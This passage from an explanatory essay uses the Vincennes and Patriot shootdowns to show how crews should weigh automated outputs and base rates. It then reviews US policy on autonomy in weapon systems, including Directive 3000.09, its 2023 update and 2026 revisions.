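The USS Vincennes and Patriot accidents involved different kinds of output. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the U.S. military's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew thought the airliner was an attacking Iranian fighter.

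In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Vincennes crew would have done better to rely more on the data their system had recorded, and the Patriot crews to rely less on how their system had classified the aircraft. Training crews to defer to the display might have prevented the first disaster but could have made the other two more likely. Crews need to know which outputs are dependable in their current situation. For example, a recorded altitude is a fairly direct measurement, whereas a label such as "missile" is an inference that depends on the software's rules.

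Both weapons were also used in conditions other than those they were mainly designed for. The Navy had developed Aegis to defend ships against massed attacks, but the Vincennes was close to a busy civilian air route. The Patriots faced relatively few enemy missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

As in the search for launchers, alerts are less likely to be right when real targets are rare. In an invented example, a system correctly labels all ten missiles that an enemy fires, but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights, the system will mistake two for missiles, and only 83 percent of its missile alerts will be right. If the enemy fires 1,000 missiles instead of ten, 99.8 percent will be right. A successful record against heavy attacks would therefore make the system look safer than it is when attacks are rare.

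An air-defence crew may still have to act on an alert that is 83 percent likely to be right, because a real missile could kill many people within seconds. Missing a real target would do much more harm here than in the launcher example, so the threshold for acting is lower. This is a reason to give crews better information before they decide, such as working identification signals from friendly aircraft and a reliable connection to air controllers.

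### What American rules require

Under Pentagon policy, a system with a good surveillance record must still be tested as a weapon. The Pentagon issued that policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It updated the directive in January 2023 but left the core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

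The 2023 version requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its other main requirements are:

- Testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
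- Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off.
- The weapon must pass a legal review, and senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.
- Testers must check the weapon again if its software changes, including through machine learning.

Exceptions to the senior approval requirement include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and some defensive systems under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the requirement when there is an urgent military need.

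The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons systems does not apply to unarmed platforms, but it covers remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). A surveillance drone could therefore operate for years before someone decided to arm it and the directive's requirements first applied. Human Rights Watch considers the policy an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

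The 2023 version also added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process, according to SOFREP's *DOD on Killer AI Robots*. Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This makes it hard to judge how well the process works, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight reviewers give to a system's earlier record.

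These requirements may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The memorandum also directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several earlier oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops.

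In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision recognises that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine, which looks ahead.

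It is also difficult to decide when surveillance software has become part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone carries the explosives. This change would be sensible because a force can make an unaltered surveillance system part of a weapon by connecting its output to an armed drone.

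A 2026 Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones shows how officials could reuse earlier evidence without assuming that every role is the same. Officials are to use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). The services do not have to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

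The memorandum does not cover launcher detectors, but the same test would work for them. If a detector moves from steering a camera to selecting targets for an armed drone, its code may stay the same, but its use has changed and a mistake can now kill someone. Reviewers could reuse measurements of how well it detects launchers in each kind of weather, but would still need to test how the armed system decides to attack.
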